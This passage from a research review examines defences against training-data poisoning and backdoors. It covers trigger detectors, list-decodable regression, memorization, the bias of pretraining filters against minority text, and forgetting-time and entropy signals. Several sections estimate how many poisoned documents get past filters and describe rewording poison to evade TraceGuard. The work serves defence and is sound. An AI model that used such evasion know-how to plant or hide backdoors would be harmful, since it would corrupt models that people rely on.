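The last assumption affects good leverage points most directly. Defences that rely on it can guarantee that no attack below a certain size will succeed, but they do so by giving little weight to anything rare. In practice, they can protect against only a small number of poisoned examples before accuracy suffers. Sever's guarantee also depends on the assumption that the gradients of clean data have limited variance.

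### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether a picture contains a hat. Let g(k) be the average output on an example with the feature, for models that trained on exactly k other examples with it. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's recorded label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

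s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed amount, than any other feature that occurs in the same number of examples. A successful attack makes this plausible. Without any poisoned examples, a model should rarely give the attacker's label to an input with the trigger, so g(0) is low. With all of them, the attack works and g is high, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason for a defence to flag the weaker of the two.

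Their detector works as follows:

1. Train 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the training images.
2. For each image, fit a linear formula that predicts the networks' output on it from which other images they trained on. The weights estimate how much each image helps with every other.
3. Search for groups of images that help one another much more than the remaining images help them.
4. Score each image by how often it appears in such groups, and remove the highest scorers.

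An exact search in step 3 would take far too long, so they ran an approximate search from 1,000 random starting points for each group size.

They tested the detector on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with between 1.5 and 10 per cent of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the networks correctly classified between 11 and 76 per cent of test images containing the trigger. Filtering raised this to between 83 and 85 per cent for every attack, but lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. A rival defence, based on the assumption that poison does not improve accuracy on clean data, did slightly better against attacks with wrong labels, but reached only 71 per cent against one clean-label attack, compared with 85 per cent for the strongest-feature detector.

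The detector discards many valid images. In seven of the eight tests, Khaddaj and colleagues removed the 5,000 images with the top 10 per cent of scores. Where the attacker had poisoned 1.5 per cent of the data, at least 4,250 of the removed images must have been valid.

One attack also violated the assumption at first. With 5 per cent of the images poisoned, even half the training set contained so many copies of the trigger that adding one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was almost zero. Training on random subsets of 30 per cent instead of 50 solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose it because they knew which images they had poisoned, but a defender would have to guess that the trigger was too common to look strong.

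Rare valid features can also be strong. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare breed of dog, where an extra picture quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed, whereas an extra picture containing sky or grass hardly matters. A group of valid examples is most at risk when its members closely resemble one another and the model would misclassify each one without training on the others. An isolated example like G is safer because it belongs to no group. The detector also cannot be used to show that the data are clean. Even in clean data, some natural feature is the strongest, and a rule that removes a fixed share of the data will remove examples that contain it. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so these tests provide little evidence about data with many rare groups.

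### Returning several models

Huber would probably have objected to deleting such groups at all. In a passage from his textbook that Pensia and colleagues quote, he doubts that high-breakdown regression is the right way to handle groups of leverage points. He argues that when the data contain sizable minority components, the statistician's task is "not to suppress them, but to disentangle them".

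Suppose the seven-point example also contained five ordinary points on the line y = −x, at the same inputs as the first five. B would fit this line exactly as well as G fits y = x, so each would be a good leverage point for its own line. Six points would fit each line, so a method that has to return a single line could only pick one arbitrarily, while list-decodable regression would return both.

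List-decodable regression assumes that a share α of the examples, which may be well below half, follows one linear rule and that the rest are arbitrary. No method that gives a single answer can succeed in this setting, because an adversary can make the corrupted examples follow a different rule, as *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (2022) explains. List-decodable regression instead returns a short list of candidate rules, at least one of which is close to the true one. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) gave the first algorithm for this that runs in polynomial time for a fixed α, returning a list of length of order 1/α. *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (2019) independently reached a similar result.

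If the data consist of several groups, each with its own rule, any of those rules could be the true one. The list must therefore contain a rule close to that of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, as *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* (2021) points out. The method thus does what Huber asked for, because it separates the minority from the majority without discarding the minority.

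Even producing a list of candidate rules requires an assumption about the inputs. Two linear rules whose coefficients differ by v agree on every input x for which x·v = 0. If too many of the good inputs satisfy this equation, it is impossible to tell from the examples which rule is right. Karmalkar and colleagues therefore require anti-concentration, which means that for every nonzero v, the share of good inputs with x·v = 0 is less than α.

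They also prove that the condition is necessary, using data in which every input variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose half of the outputs equal the i-th input variable and the other half equal 1 minus that variable. Given the inputs, each output is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever i is, so the data contain no information about i. A useful list therefore needs at least one candidate for each of the d variables, however large d is. Many real data sets consist largely of such yes-or-no variables.

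Running time is another obstacle. For normally distributed inputs, Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm takes time d/α raised to a power of order 1/α⁸. When α is one third, 1/α⁸ is already 6,561. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* gives evidence that the exponential dependence on 1/α is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms.

*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using information about where the data came from. It assumes that the examples arrive in batches, one from each source, and that a share α of the batches are entirely clean. Averaging within a batch reduces the noise, so even small batches make the problem much easier. The algorithm refines its candidates in rounds and prunes them, since their number would otherwise soon grow far too large. It keeps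 a candidate only if, on some share α of the batches, that candidate fits better than any distant one. The method suits data from many users who each contribute a few records. An attacker who could slip one bad record into nearly every batch would violate the assumption.

A list of candidates does not show which of them an attacker planted, so someone still has to choose, perhaps using a few verified examples. The approach also suits only sizable minorities, the kind Huber specified. A list would need around 600,000 entries to cover a group as small as the poison in Souly and colleagues' largest model.

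### The reply that real tasks have structure

Supporters of the other three views can accept these theorems and still defend their filters. A straight line's prediction at x = 10 depends on every point in the data, so the line is not locally dependent and the subpopulation theorem does not apply to it. Pensia and colleagues' guarantee assumes a linear model and well-behaved inputs, but an analyst may have good reasons to accept both assumptions.

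Manoj and Blum (2021) show how much such structure can achieve in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define a model class's memorization capacity as the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs to which the class can assign arbitrary labels while still classifying all ordinary data correctly. As restated in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), no backdoor attack of the kind they study can succeed if this capacity is zero for the inputs that a trigger can produce. If it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. In the small example, straight lines have no spare capacity because two ordinary points fix the line. The curves through the five ordinary points have one free coefficient, c, which can be chosen to fit any output at x = 10.

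Linear models can still be vulnerable. If the clean data vary in only a few of the many directions available to the model, an attacker can use one of the other directions as a trigger. With enough unused directions, a random one will work, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the data. A known margin between the classes helps the defender. Manoj and Blum prove that if the trigger moves inputs by no more than this margin, a linear classifier that must keep the full margin cannot fit a sufficiently poisoned training set. The failure to fit shows that something is wrong with the training set, but it doesn't identify the poisoned examples.

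The reply is much weaker for a neural network that can fit every label in its training set, right or wrong, because such a network has plenty of spare capacity. More robust training may not avoid the problem either. Manoj and Blum show that, under assumptions that include knowing which triggers are possible, learning a classifier that resists backdoors is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples.

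Tests of existing filters give some support to both sides. Jagielski and colleagues applied TRIM and Sever to face photographs with two poisoned examples for every clean one in the attacked group, and gave both filters the exact number of poisoned examples. They trained only the last layer of the network, so the trained part was a linear classifier on fixed features. TRIM eliminated a loss of 48 percentage points in accuracy in the worst-hit group, but in another group the loss rose from 24 points to 26. Sever reduced the 48-point loss to 17 points and the 24-point loss to 18.

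They also constructed a small example with logistic regression, which the subpopulation theorem does not cover. It had three groups of 20 points each, and they aimed 30 poisoned points at one group. The poison shifted the model so far that TRIM flagged the genuine points in that group as poisoned, and removing them made the damage worse.

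## What filters catch and what they discard

Every filter described so far removes some valid examples along with the poison. Those who would remove atypical inputs accept this loss for the sake of safety, while critics of filtering object that it falls mostly on the rarest parts of the data. Whether the loss is justified depends on how useful those examples were to the model and how much poison the filter catches.

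### What a rare example is worth

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed what researchers now call the long-tail theory. The theory treats a data set as a mixture of subpopulations, a few common and many rare, whose frequencies the learner does not know in advance. In a set of bird photographs, for example, each combination of species, angle and setting is a subpopulation. The theory also assumes that the learner cannot label a subpopulation reliably before seeing at least one example from it.

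Some subpopulations will appear exactly once among n training examples. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, other members are likely to turn up later, and learning that example's label helps with all of them. If it is far rarer, the label is practically useless. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner has to fit both kinds to get close to the best possible accuracy.

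Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least

opt + τ × (expected number of examples seen once that the learner gets wrong),

where opt is the lowest error that any learner could achieve, and

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. A subpopulation appears exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ is the average frequency of those that do.

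Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. The value of τ is 0.47/n, five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error is about 15 per cent, and a learner that doesn't fit these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. A filter that deleted all of them would do the same damage, because a model cannot fit examples it never sees.

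The theory also covers wrong labels. If the observed label is more likely to be right than any other by a margin κ, the loss of accuracy from ignoring the example is multiplied by κ. With two classes and 1 per cent of the single examples mislabelled, κ is 0.98, so ignoring them reduces accuracy almost as much as if every label were correct. If an attacker had planted nearly half of them, κ would be close to zero and a filter could discard them all with little loss of accuracy. But the theory measures only accuracy. It leaves out the harm a backdoor can do, which may be large even when the backdoor depends on a handful of examples.

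### Removing memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They measured how far a network memorizes the label of a training image by comparing two probabilities:

mem = P(correct label when the image is in the training set) − P(correct label when it is not).

A value near 1 means that an image's label is hard to predict from the rest of the data. Retraining without each image in turn would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained thousands of networks on random 70 per cent subsets and compared those trained on a given image with those that were not.

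The images with high values were a mixture of atypical photographs and mislabelled ones. In ImageNet, 32 per cent of the images had values of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is small but surprising, because the high-value images included so many labelling errors.

Removing training data can lower average accuracy slightly while lowering accuracy on some test images much more. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those appeared in only one pair. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from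 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

Part of this effect comes from how the data were collected. The strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But more than 80 per cent of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of these showed similar-looking things in unrelated photographs. The same search in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, found only 35 pairs, so filtering can lose much less when the data vary little.

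More recent work supports this. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) kept all the training images but suppressed memorization, using a version of ImageNet with some classes made deliberately scarce. The network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while classes with more images sometimes improved. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine what they have memorized from different rare examples. If so, deleting a rare example could harm predictions on inputs that only partly resemble it.

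The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing errors can harm a model when the data are very noisy, and that some of the theoretical results may not carry over to typical data sets.

None of this lets a filter separate useful examples from useless ones. *SoK* (2023), another survey of memorization, explains that an example of either kind has a large effect on the model's prediction for that example, but only a useful one also improves the prediction for at least one test example. To use this difference, a defender would need correctly labelled test examples from every rare group, and those are the hardest to collect.

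### Pretraining filters and minority text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from a huge amount of general text, mostly from the web. Developers filter this text mainly for quality and offensive content rather than poison, but their filters provide the best evidence of what happens to rare valid text when developers use an automatic score to choose what to keep.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) applied several of these filters to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A filter for English text kept 28.2 per cent of the archive, the rules behind the RefinedWeb data set kept 13 per cent, and the stricter pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline kept 2.1 per cent.

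Filters can also remove some varieties of English more than others. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, which has its own grammatical rules. The pretraining data set C4 is available with and without a filter that removes pages containing any word on a block list. A classifier labelled 447,032 documents as African American Language in the unfiltered version and 280,604 in the filtered version. The filter therefore removed 37 per cent of these documents, compared with about 8 per cent of all documents. They also tested 16 automatic filters on pages from another data set, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans.

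The classifier is a weak point in this evidence. Native speakers checked C4 documents that it had given a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and found features of African American Language in only 31 per cent. Many of the wrongly labelled documents were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a quality filter may be right to remove. The filter test used documents with probabilities of at least 0.8, so some of the apparent bias may come from such lists.

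Filters differ in which group's mentions they remove most often. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on English pages that mention people listed in Wikidata, a public database. For three of these filters, the table shows the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that the filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and some ethnic minorities in Western countries.

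| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to a selected web collection | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which fits their results for the word list and two of the three toxicity classifiers they tested. But the two quality filters removed proportionally more mentions of men, and they removed far more text overall. A developer who corrected for one filter's bias could easily make another filter's bias worse.

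For small languages, there is also often little good text to compare a document with. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores web pages using a simple language model trained on Wikipedia. The pipeline effectively removes minority dialects and languages with little text, partly because automatic language identification is unreliable for them. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a collection of text in Pashto, excludes any document in which less than 70 per cent of the text is in Pashto script. This cutoff removed mislabelled documents and also genuine ones whose writers switch between languages. It does not distinguish between the two, much as the hat value does not distinguish between G and B.

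Even with a carefully chosen reference, a filter can remove a larger share of documents from the reference's own source than from other sources. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) collected every five-character sequence in 2,221 of the longer Somali Wikipedia articles, scored each document by the share of its sequences that appeared in this collection, and dropped the lowest 15 per cent. The filter removed 5.76 per cent of the documents from one web source, 18.18 per cent from another, and 20.61 per cent from Wikipedia. Short articles full of unusual names may explain the Wikipedia figure.

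*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that the sample of good text used to train a quality filter strongly affects which fields of knowledge the filter keeps. Drawing a different sample changed the resulting model's performance more than retraining the model with a different random seed did.

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for three Kenyan languages, separates recordings that are "hard but valid" from those with wrong transcripts. This is nearly the same distinction as between good and bad leverage points. The paper warns that excessive filtering can erase dialects and rare terms, and recommends asking native speakers to judge doubtful cases instead of making the automatic rules stricter.

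### Whether the discarded text was worth keeping

Mohri and colleagues tested whether models perform better without the text that quality filters remove. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. In the main comparison, the smallest model did better with most of the filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered text if they trained on it long enough. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, unless these documents outnumbered the ordinary ones eight to one.

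This result weakens the case for quality filtering when computing power is plentiful, but that much computing power may not be available for a long time. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a data set of 240 trillion tokens, training would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations before the unfiltered version outperformed the filtered one. That is about 50 million times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their largest model.

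Filtering can still help when less computing power is available. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German-language models learned more from several passes over a small, high-quality selection than from one pass over a larger, less filtered collection. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad text at scale, but not to select a tiny set of the best text, because such a set lacks variety.

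Neither side of this debate has shown that unfiltered data are safe. Mohri and colleagues did not test poisoning, and they acknowledge that someone could write false documents that look exactly like good ones. A model can learn to ignore random words because nothing in ordinary text resembles them, but a backdoor works because the model learns from the poisoned documents.

### TraceGuard on poisoned and clean data

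Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, developed a filter specifically for poison. It screens pairs of images and texts, which developers use to train models that connect pictures with words. Like Sever, it looks for examples that push the model in the same direction, but it searches for signs of this in the data instead of computing gradients. The filter works as follows:

1. Use existing image and text models to find each pair's ten nearest neighbours, once by image and once by text.
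2. Compute six features. Some measure whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, and the others look for phrases that recur across the data or fit badly with the image.
3. Combine the features into five rankings, and count how many of these place each pair in their top 10 per cent.
4. Choose one ranking and a cutoff that separates pairs with high counts from the rest. If no cutoff does this clearly enough, use the smallest share on a preset list.
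5. Look for a better-defined group, such as pairs that share an uncommon phrase, and remove whichever group stands out most.

TraceGuard does not require the defender to know the attack or the share of poison. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned image-text pairs and 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. VDC, the best of the three other filters compared, checks whether the image and text are consistent. It removed 46.9 per cent of the poisoned pairs and 23.0 per cent of the clean ones. In models trained on the data that TraceGuard had filtered, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Removing the same number of pairs at random had almost no effect on one attack, BadCLIP++, which still succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent after TraceGuard.

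The share of poison a filter catches is an imperfect guide to how well it protects the model. TraceGuard caught 91 per cent of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94 per cent of the time. In a control run, removing all the poison lowered the attack's success rate to 1.55 per cent. *Δ-Influence*, by contrast, stopped one attack by removing only 19 per cent of the poisoned images.

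Clean accuracy can drop after filtering even when every valid example stays in the training data. For two attacks, Shadowcast and MP-Nav, it fell by 18.8 and 14.2 percentage points after filtering. It fell at least as far in a control run in which Li and colleagues removed only the poison that TraceGuard had detected and kept every clean pair.

The filter was also run on data with no poison, where every removal is a mistake. It removed between 5 and 10 per cent of each of three single-source data sets. It removed 20 per cent of a mixture of four sources in equal numbers, and the losses were very uneven.

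| Source in the mixture | Share removed (%) |
|---|---|
| COCO, validation set | 5.73 |
| COCO, training set | 7.07 |
| CIRR | 25.77 |
| CC3M | 41.42 |

On its own, CC3M had lost only 5.00 per cent. Its pairs were of the same kind in both tests, but in the mixture they appeared alongside data from other sources. Half of the mixture came from COCO, whose captions plainly describe everyday photographs. CC3M takes its captions from the web, and CIRR's texts describe how one image differs from another. The filter probably treated the dominant style as normal and the other two as suspicious. "Good" and "bad" depend on the majority here as well, and a source can become a minority when a developer adds more data of another kind.

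Each source made up a quarter of this mixture, so the test does not show what would happen to a source that contributed 1 per cent. Such a source would have even less influence on what the filter treats as normal, although the filter might also miss a very small one. Requiring several features to agree does not reliably protect valid data. In clean CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43 per cent of the pairs that ranked in the top tenth on at least three of the six features.

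The filter cannot identify a data set as clean, because step 4 always selects something. It can also remove valid data without catching any poison. In a test that varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison, it caught none at any of the four nonzero rates below 5 per cent, but still removed 10 per cent of the data each time. In the main test, it caught all the poison from the same attack, even though only about 0.3 per cent of the data was poisoned. Results from one data set may therefore be a poor guide to results on another, even when the attack is the same.

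### Standard detectors on fine-tuning data

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of instructions and responses, some of which may come from the public. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested four ways of screening such data. They mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 valid ones from a collection of mathematics problems. They ran three text anomaly detectors on the instructions, on the responses, and on both together, and had a language model judge the quality of each record.

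The detectors were set to flag 2 per cent of the records, about the true share of poison. A real defender would not know that share. The best result came from a detector called CVDD when it examined only the responses. Its precision, the share of flagged records that were poisoned, was 0.369, and its recall, the share of poisoned records that it flagged, was 0.388. These combine into an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would be perfect. The detector found about 38 poisoned records and flagged about 65 valid ones.

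The same detector found no poison when it examined only the instructions, and five of the ten combinations of method and text found none. The language model's precision was 0.017, slightly worse than picking records at random. The poisoned records were relevant, fluent and harmless-looking, so they had few anomalies for a general detector to pick up. These results come from one attack on one dataset. Clumsier poison would be easier to find, but an attacker who knows that someone will screen the data has good reason to avoid it.

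### When poison is as scarce as a rare subject

Furukawa and Oprea's detectors had an easier task because one record in 51 was poisoned. The share can be far smaller in pretraining data. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, which made up only 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and far less of the largest model's. Valid documents on an obscure subject may be just as scarce, so a filter cannot distinguish them from poisoned ones by rarity alone.

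Suppose a million documents include 250 poisoned ones and 10,000 that are valid but rare. A filter that catches 99 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly removes 5 per cent of the rare ones will remove about 248 poisoned documents and 500 valid ones, so two-thirds of what it removes is valid. If it also removes 0.1 per cent of the other 989,750 documents, it discards another 990 valid ones, and only about one in seven of the removed documents is poisoned.

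The filters in the tests above made many more mistakes than this. The table applies their measured rates to the same million documents. The rates come from other kinds of data with much higher shares of poison, so the figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

| Filter | Poisoned documents caught, out of 250 | Valid documents removed | Valid removed per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard | 246 | 54,000 | 220 |
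| VDC | 117 | 230,000 | 2,000 |
| CVDD on responses | 97 | 13,000 | 130 |

If the amount of clean text doubles and the filter's error rates stay the same, the filter removes twice as many valid documents. The number of poisoned documents does not have to grow, and if it stays the same, the filter removes twice as many valid documents for each poisoned one it catches.

Filtering can still be worthwhile at these ratios, since most developers would gladly give up 500 documents out of a million to prevent a backdoor. Which 500 they lose matters more. If the 10,000 rare documents cover 100 subjects equally and the filter removes 5 per cent of each, every subject keeps 95 of its 100 documents and the model will lose little. If the filter instead removes all the documents on five subjects, the overall false positive rate is the same, but the model may learn nothing about those subjects. TraceGuard's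 results on mixed data and the block list's effect on C4 suggest that real losses are closer to the uneven case than an average rate implies.

A filter that caught 60 per cent of the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' attack would leave 100, which was too few to plant their backdoor, so it might stop that attack. An attacker could respond by planting more, but would need 25,000 documents to get 250 past a filter that catches 99 per cent, which would be much harder to arrange. With CVDD's recall of 39 per cent, about 410 would be enough.

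This calculation assumes that the attacker can't improve the documents themselves. Li and colleagues tested this assumption by giving an attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. For two of the three attacks, rewording the poisoned texts didn't affect detection, and altering the images to evade the filter mostly ruined the attack. For the third, alternating between two wordings reduced the share of poison caught from 100 to 13 per cent without weakening the attack.

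## Whether neural-network training can tell rare examples from wrong ones

A robust regression line separates G from B because B cannot pull the line towards itself and so keeps a large residual. A large neural network fits both rare valid examples and mislabelled ones, so neither kind has a large residual by the end of training. A defender who wants a similar signal has to look at what happens during training.

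### Why wrong labels stand out early

Before a network memorizes incorrect labels, its predictions contradict them for a while. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports tests on CIFAR-10 in which the share of mislabelled training images for which the network predicted the incorrect label first fell, then rose to 100 per cent. The same pattern appeared at several rates of labelling error.

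Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, explain this in terms of gradients. Each training step changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on a batch of examples. For an input x, the step raises the predicted probability of class c roughly in proportion to

⟨∇ℓ(c, x), ∇L⟩,

where ∇ℓ(c, x) is the gradient of the loss that x would have if its label were c, and ∇L is the gradient of the batch's average loss. Correctly labelled images of a class resemble one another, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. Randomly mislabelled images have little in common, so their gradients mostly cancel. Early in training, the correct labels therefore dominate ∇L, and even for a cat labelled "dog" the probability of "cat" rises fastest. Once the network fits the correct examples, their gradients shrink. The gradients of the mislabelled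 examples then take over, and the network memorizes the wrong labels.

Older methods trust examples whose loss is small early in training. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* describes iterative trimmed loss minimization, which applies TRIM's repeated trimming to neural networks. But some valid examples are hard to learn and also have a high loss at this stage, so a strict cutoff discards them. Loosening the cutoff to keep them also lets in wrong labels.

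### Second-split forgetting

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, measure how long a network retains a label after training on it stops. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into two halves.
2. Train a network on the first half until it predicts the given label of every example there.
3. Continue training the same network on the second half alone, and check its predictions for the first half after each pass through the data.
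4. For each example in the first half, record the pass after which the network never again predicts its given label. This is the example's forgetting time.

When a network trains on one half of a dataset and then on the other, the examples from the first half that it forgets soonest are the most suspicious. Suppose the first half contains a cat labelled "dog". The second half contains many similar cats with the correct label, and training on them pushes the prediction for the mislabelled cat towards "cat". A rare valid example may have nothing like it in the second half to contradict its label, so the prediction for it only drifts.

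Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with many more parameters than examples. In their setting, each group of inputs has its own k informative variables with mean μ, and everything else is noise. The first half contains one mislabelled example from a common group and one valid example from a rare group, while the second half contains no examples of either kind. An example's margin is positive when the classifier predicts its given label. After T passes over the first half, and leaving out small constants, the margins during the second stage are

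log T + noise − kμ²W for the mislabelled example, and

log T + noise for the rare one.

W is the total weight that the second stage has given to examples from the mislabelled example's true group. As training continues, W grows and the first margin falls below zero, but no term lowers the second margin. The theorem states that at some point the classifier has very probably forgotten the mislabelled example and still gets the rare one right. If training continues forever, the prediction for the rare example becomes equally likely to be right or wrong, so the difference is partly lost.

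Maini and colleagues changed 10 per cent of the labels at random. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled image ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. "Learning time" is the pass after which the network predicts the given label for the rest of the first stage, and "early accuracy" is based on the number of passes in that stage on which it predicts that label.

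| Data set | Learning time | Early accuracy | Forgetting time | Learning and forgetting times combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.973 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Imagenette | 0.834 | 0.912 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.740 | 0.900 | 0.938 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.700 | 0.899 | 0.865 | 0.926 |

Early accuracy is a better detector than forgetting time on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 the network's average confidence in the label during the first stage is slightly better, at 0.947. The main advantage of forgetting time is in which valid examples it spares. When Maini and colleagues removed increasing numbers of the images the network learned slowest from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell much further than when they removed images at random, as the long-tail theory would predict if many of those images were rare and useful. Removing the images the network forgot soonest improved accuracy when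 some labels were wrong, and did less harm than random removal when all the labels were correct.

They also tested rarity directly by grouping the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger classes, each with five subclasses of between about 30 and 500 images. Learning time depended strongly on subclass size, but forgetting time hardly did, so a filter based on forgetting time should be less biased against small groups. However, even the smallest subclass had about 15 images in each half, so the experiment tested small groups, not isolated examples like G.

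### Where the forgetting signal fails

Other training data can contradict some valid examples. Maini and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horses from aeroplanes, and among the first images it forgot were aeroplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. The labels were correct, but the network had learned to rely on the background, and training on the second half of the data reinforced this reliance. These images are good leverage points, and the filter would remove them.

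The opposite mistake matters more for poisoning. In the main simulation, all the mislabelled examples came from common groups. When Maini and colleagues drew them from rare groups, the network forgot them about as slowly as rare valid examples, because the second half contained too little evidence about the correct label. Forgetting time can therefore separate wrong labels in common groups from correct labels in rare ones, but it cannot separate wrong labels from correct ones within a rare group. G and B pose this problem because they have the same input.

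How much the second half can correct depends on the model. Suppose the first half contains the five ordinary points and B, and the second half contains five more ordinary points at the same inputs. A straight line fitted to the first half has a slope of −0.79. Further training on the second half returns the slope to 1, and B's residual grows from −1.79 to −20. Now take the more flexible curve

y = βx + c·x(x² − 1)(x² − 4),

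which passes through the whole first half when β = 1 and c = −1/4752. The last term is zero at every ordinary input, so the second half produces no gradient for c. The curve continues to pass through B however long training lasts.

The method also needs a suitable learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a very low rate, a large network learns the second half without forgetting the first, so nearly all examples look alike, while at a very high rate it may forget everything. Within a reasonable range, the ranking was fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between runs that differed only in their random seed.

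### Entropy and agreement with the label

Other signals require only one training run. The entropy of a prediction measures how uncertain it is. If the network gives class k a probability of pₖ, the entropy is

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K),

where K is the number of classes. It is zero when one class has a probability of 1 and highest when all the classes are equally likely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, tracked it while training networks on medical images. For correctly labelled images it usually fell steadily, while for mislabelled ones it stayed high.

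But entropy also stayed high for valid images that were hard to learn. In one comparison, a correctly labelled ordinary mole and another mole mislabelled as melanoma had almost identical entropy curves. Hard valid images and mislabelled images differed in how often the network's prediction matched the given label. It matched almost throughout training for easy valid images and some of the time for hard valid ones, but mostly did not match for mislabelled ones.

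Li and colleagues therefore give the entropy a plus sign when the prediction matches the label and a minus sign when it does not, then add up the results over all the passes. For example, suppose two images each have an entropy of 0.9 in all 150 passes, so both would score 135 without the signs. If one is a hard but valid image whose prediction disagrees with the label in the first 50 passes and agrees in the remaining 100, its score is 0.9 × (100 − 50) = 45. If the other is mislabelled and its prediction agrees with the label in only 10 passes, its score is 0.9 × (10 − 140) = −117.

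The table gives F1 scores showing what each part of the method adds when 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Li and colleagues replaced correct labels mainly with ones that a reference network tended to confuse with them, which makes the errors more realistic than random ones.

| Images | Entropy, all passes | Signed entropy, last pass only | Signed entropy, all passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.353 | 0.357 | 0.478 |
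| Retinas | 0.429 | 0.392 | 0.466 |
| Prostate tissue | 0.518 | 0.417 | 0.732 |

Signed entropy over all passes was the best of the three on every data set and at every error rate from 10 to 50 per cent. The poor results from the last pass fit the argument that a trained network's final predictions reveal little about its training labels.

The skin data contain about 10,000 images, so about 1,000 labels were wrong. At an F1 score of 0.478, if the filter flagged 1,000 images, about 480 would be mislabelled and 520 would be correctly labelled. The method did better on real errors in chest X-ray labels, with an F1 score of 0.836 compared with 0.803 for the best of ten other methods.

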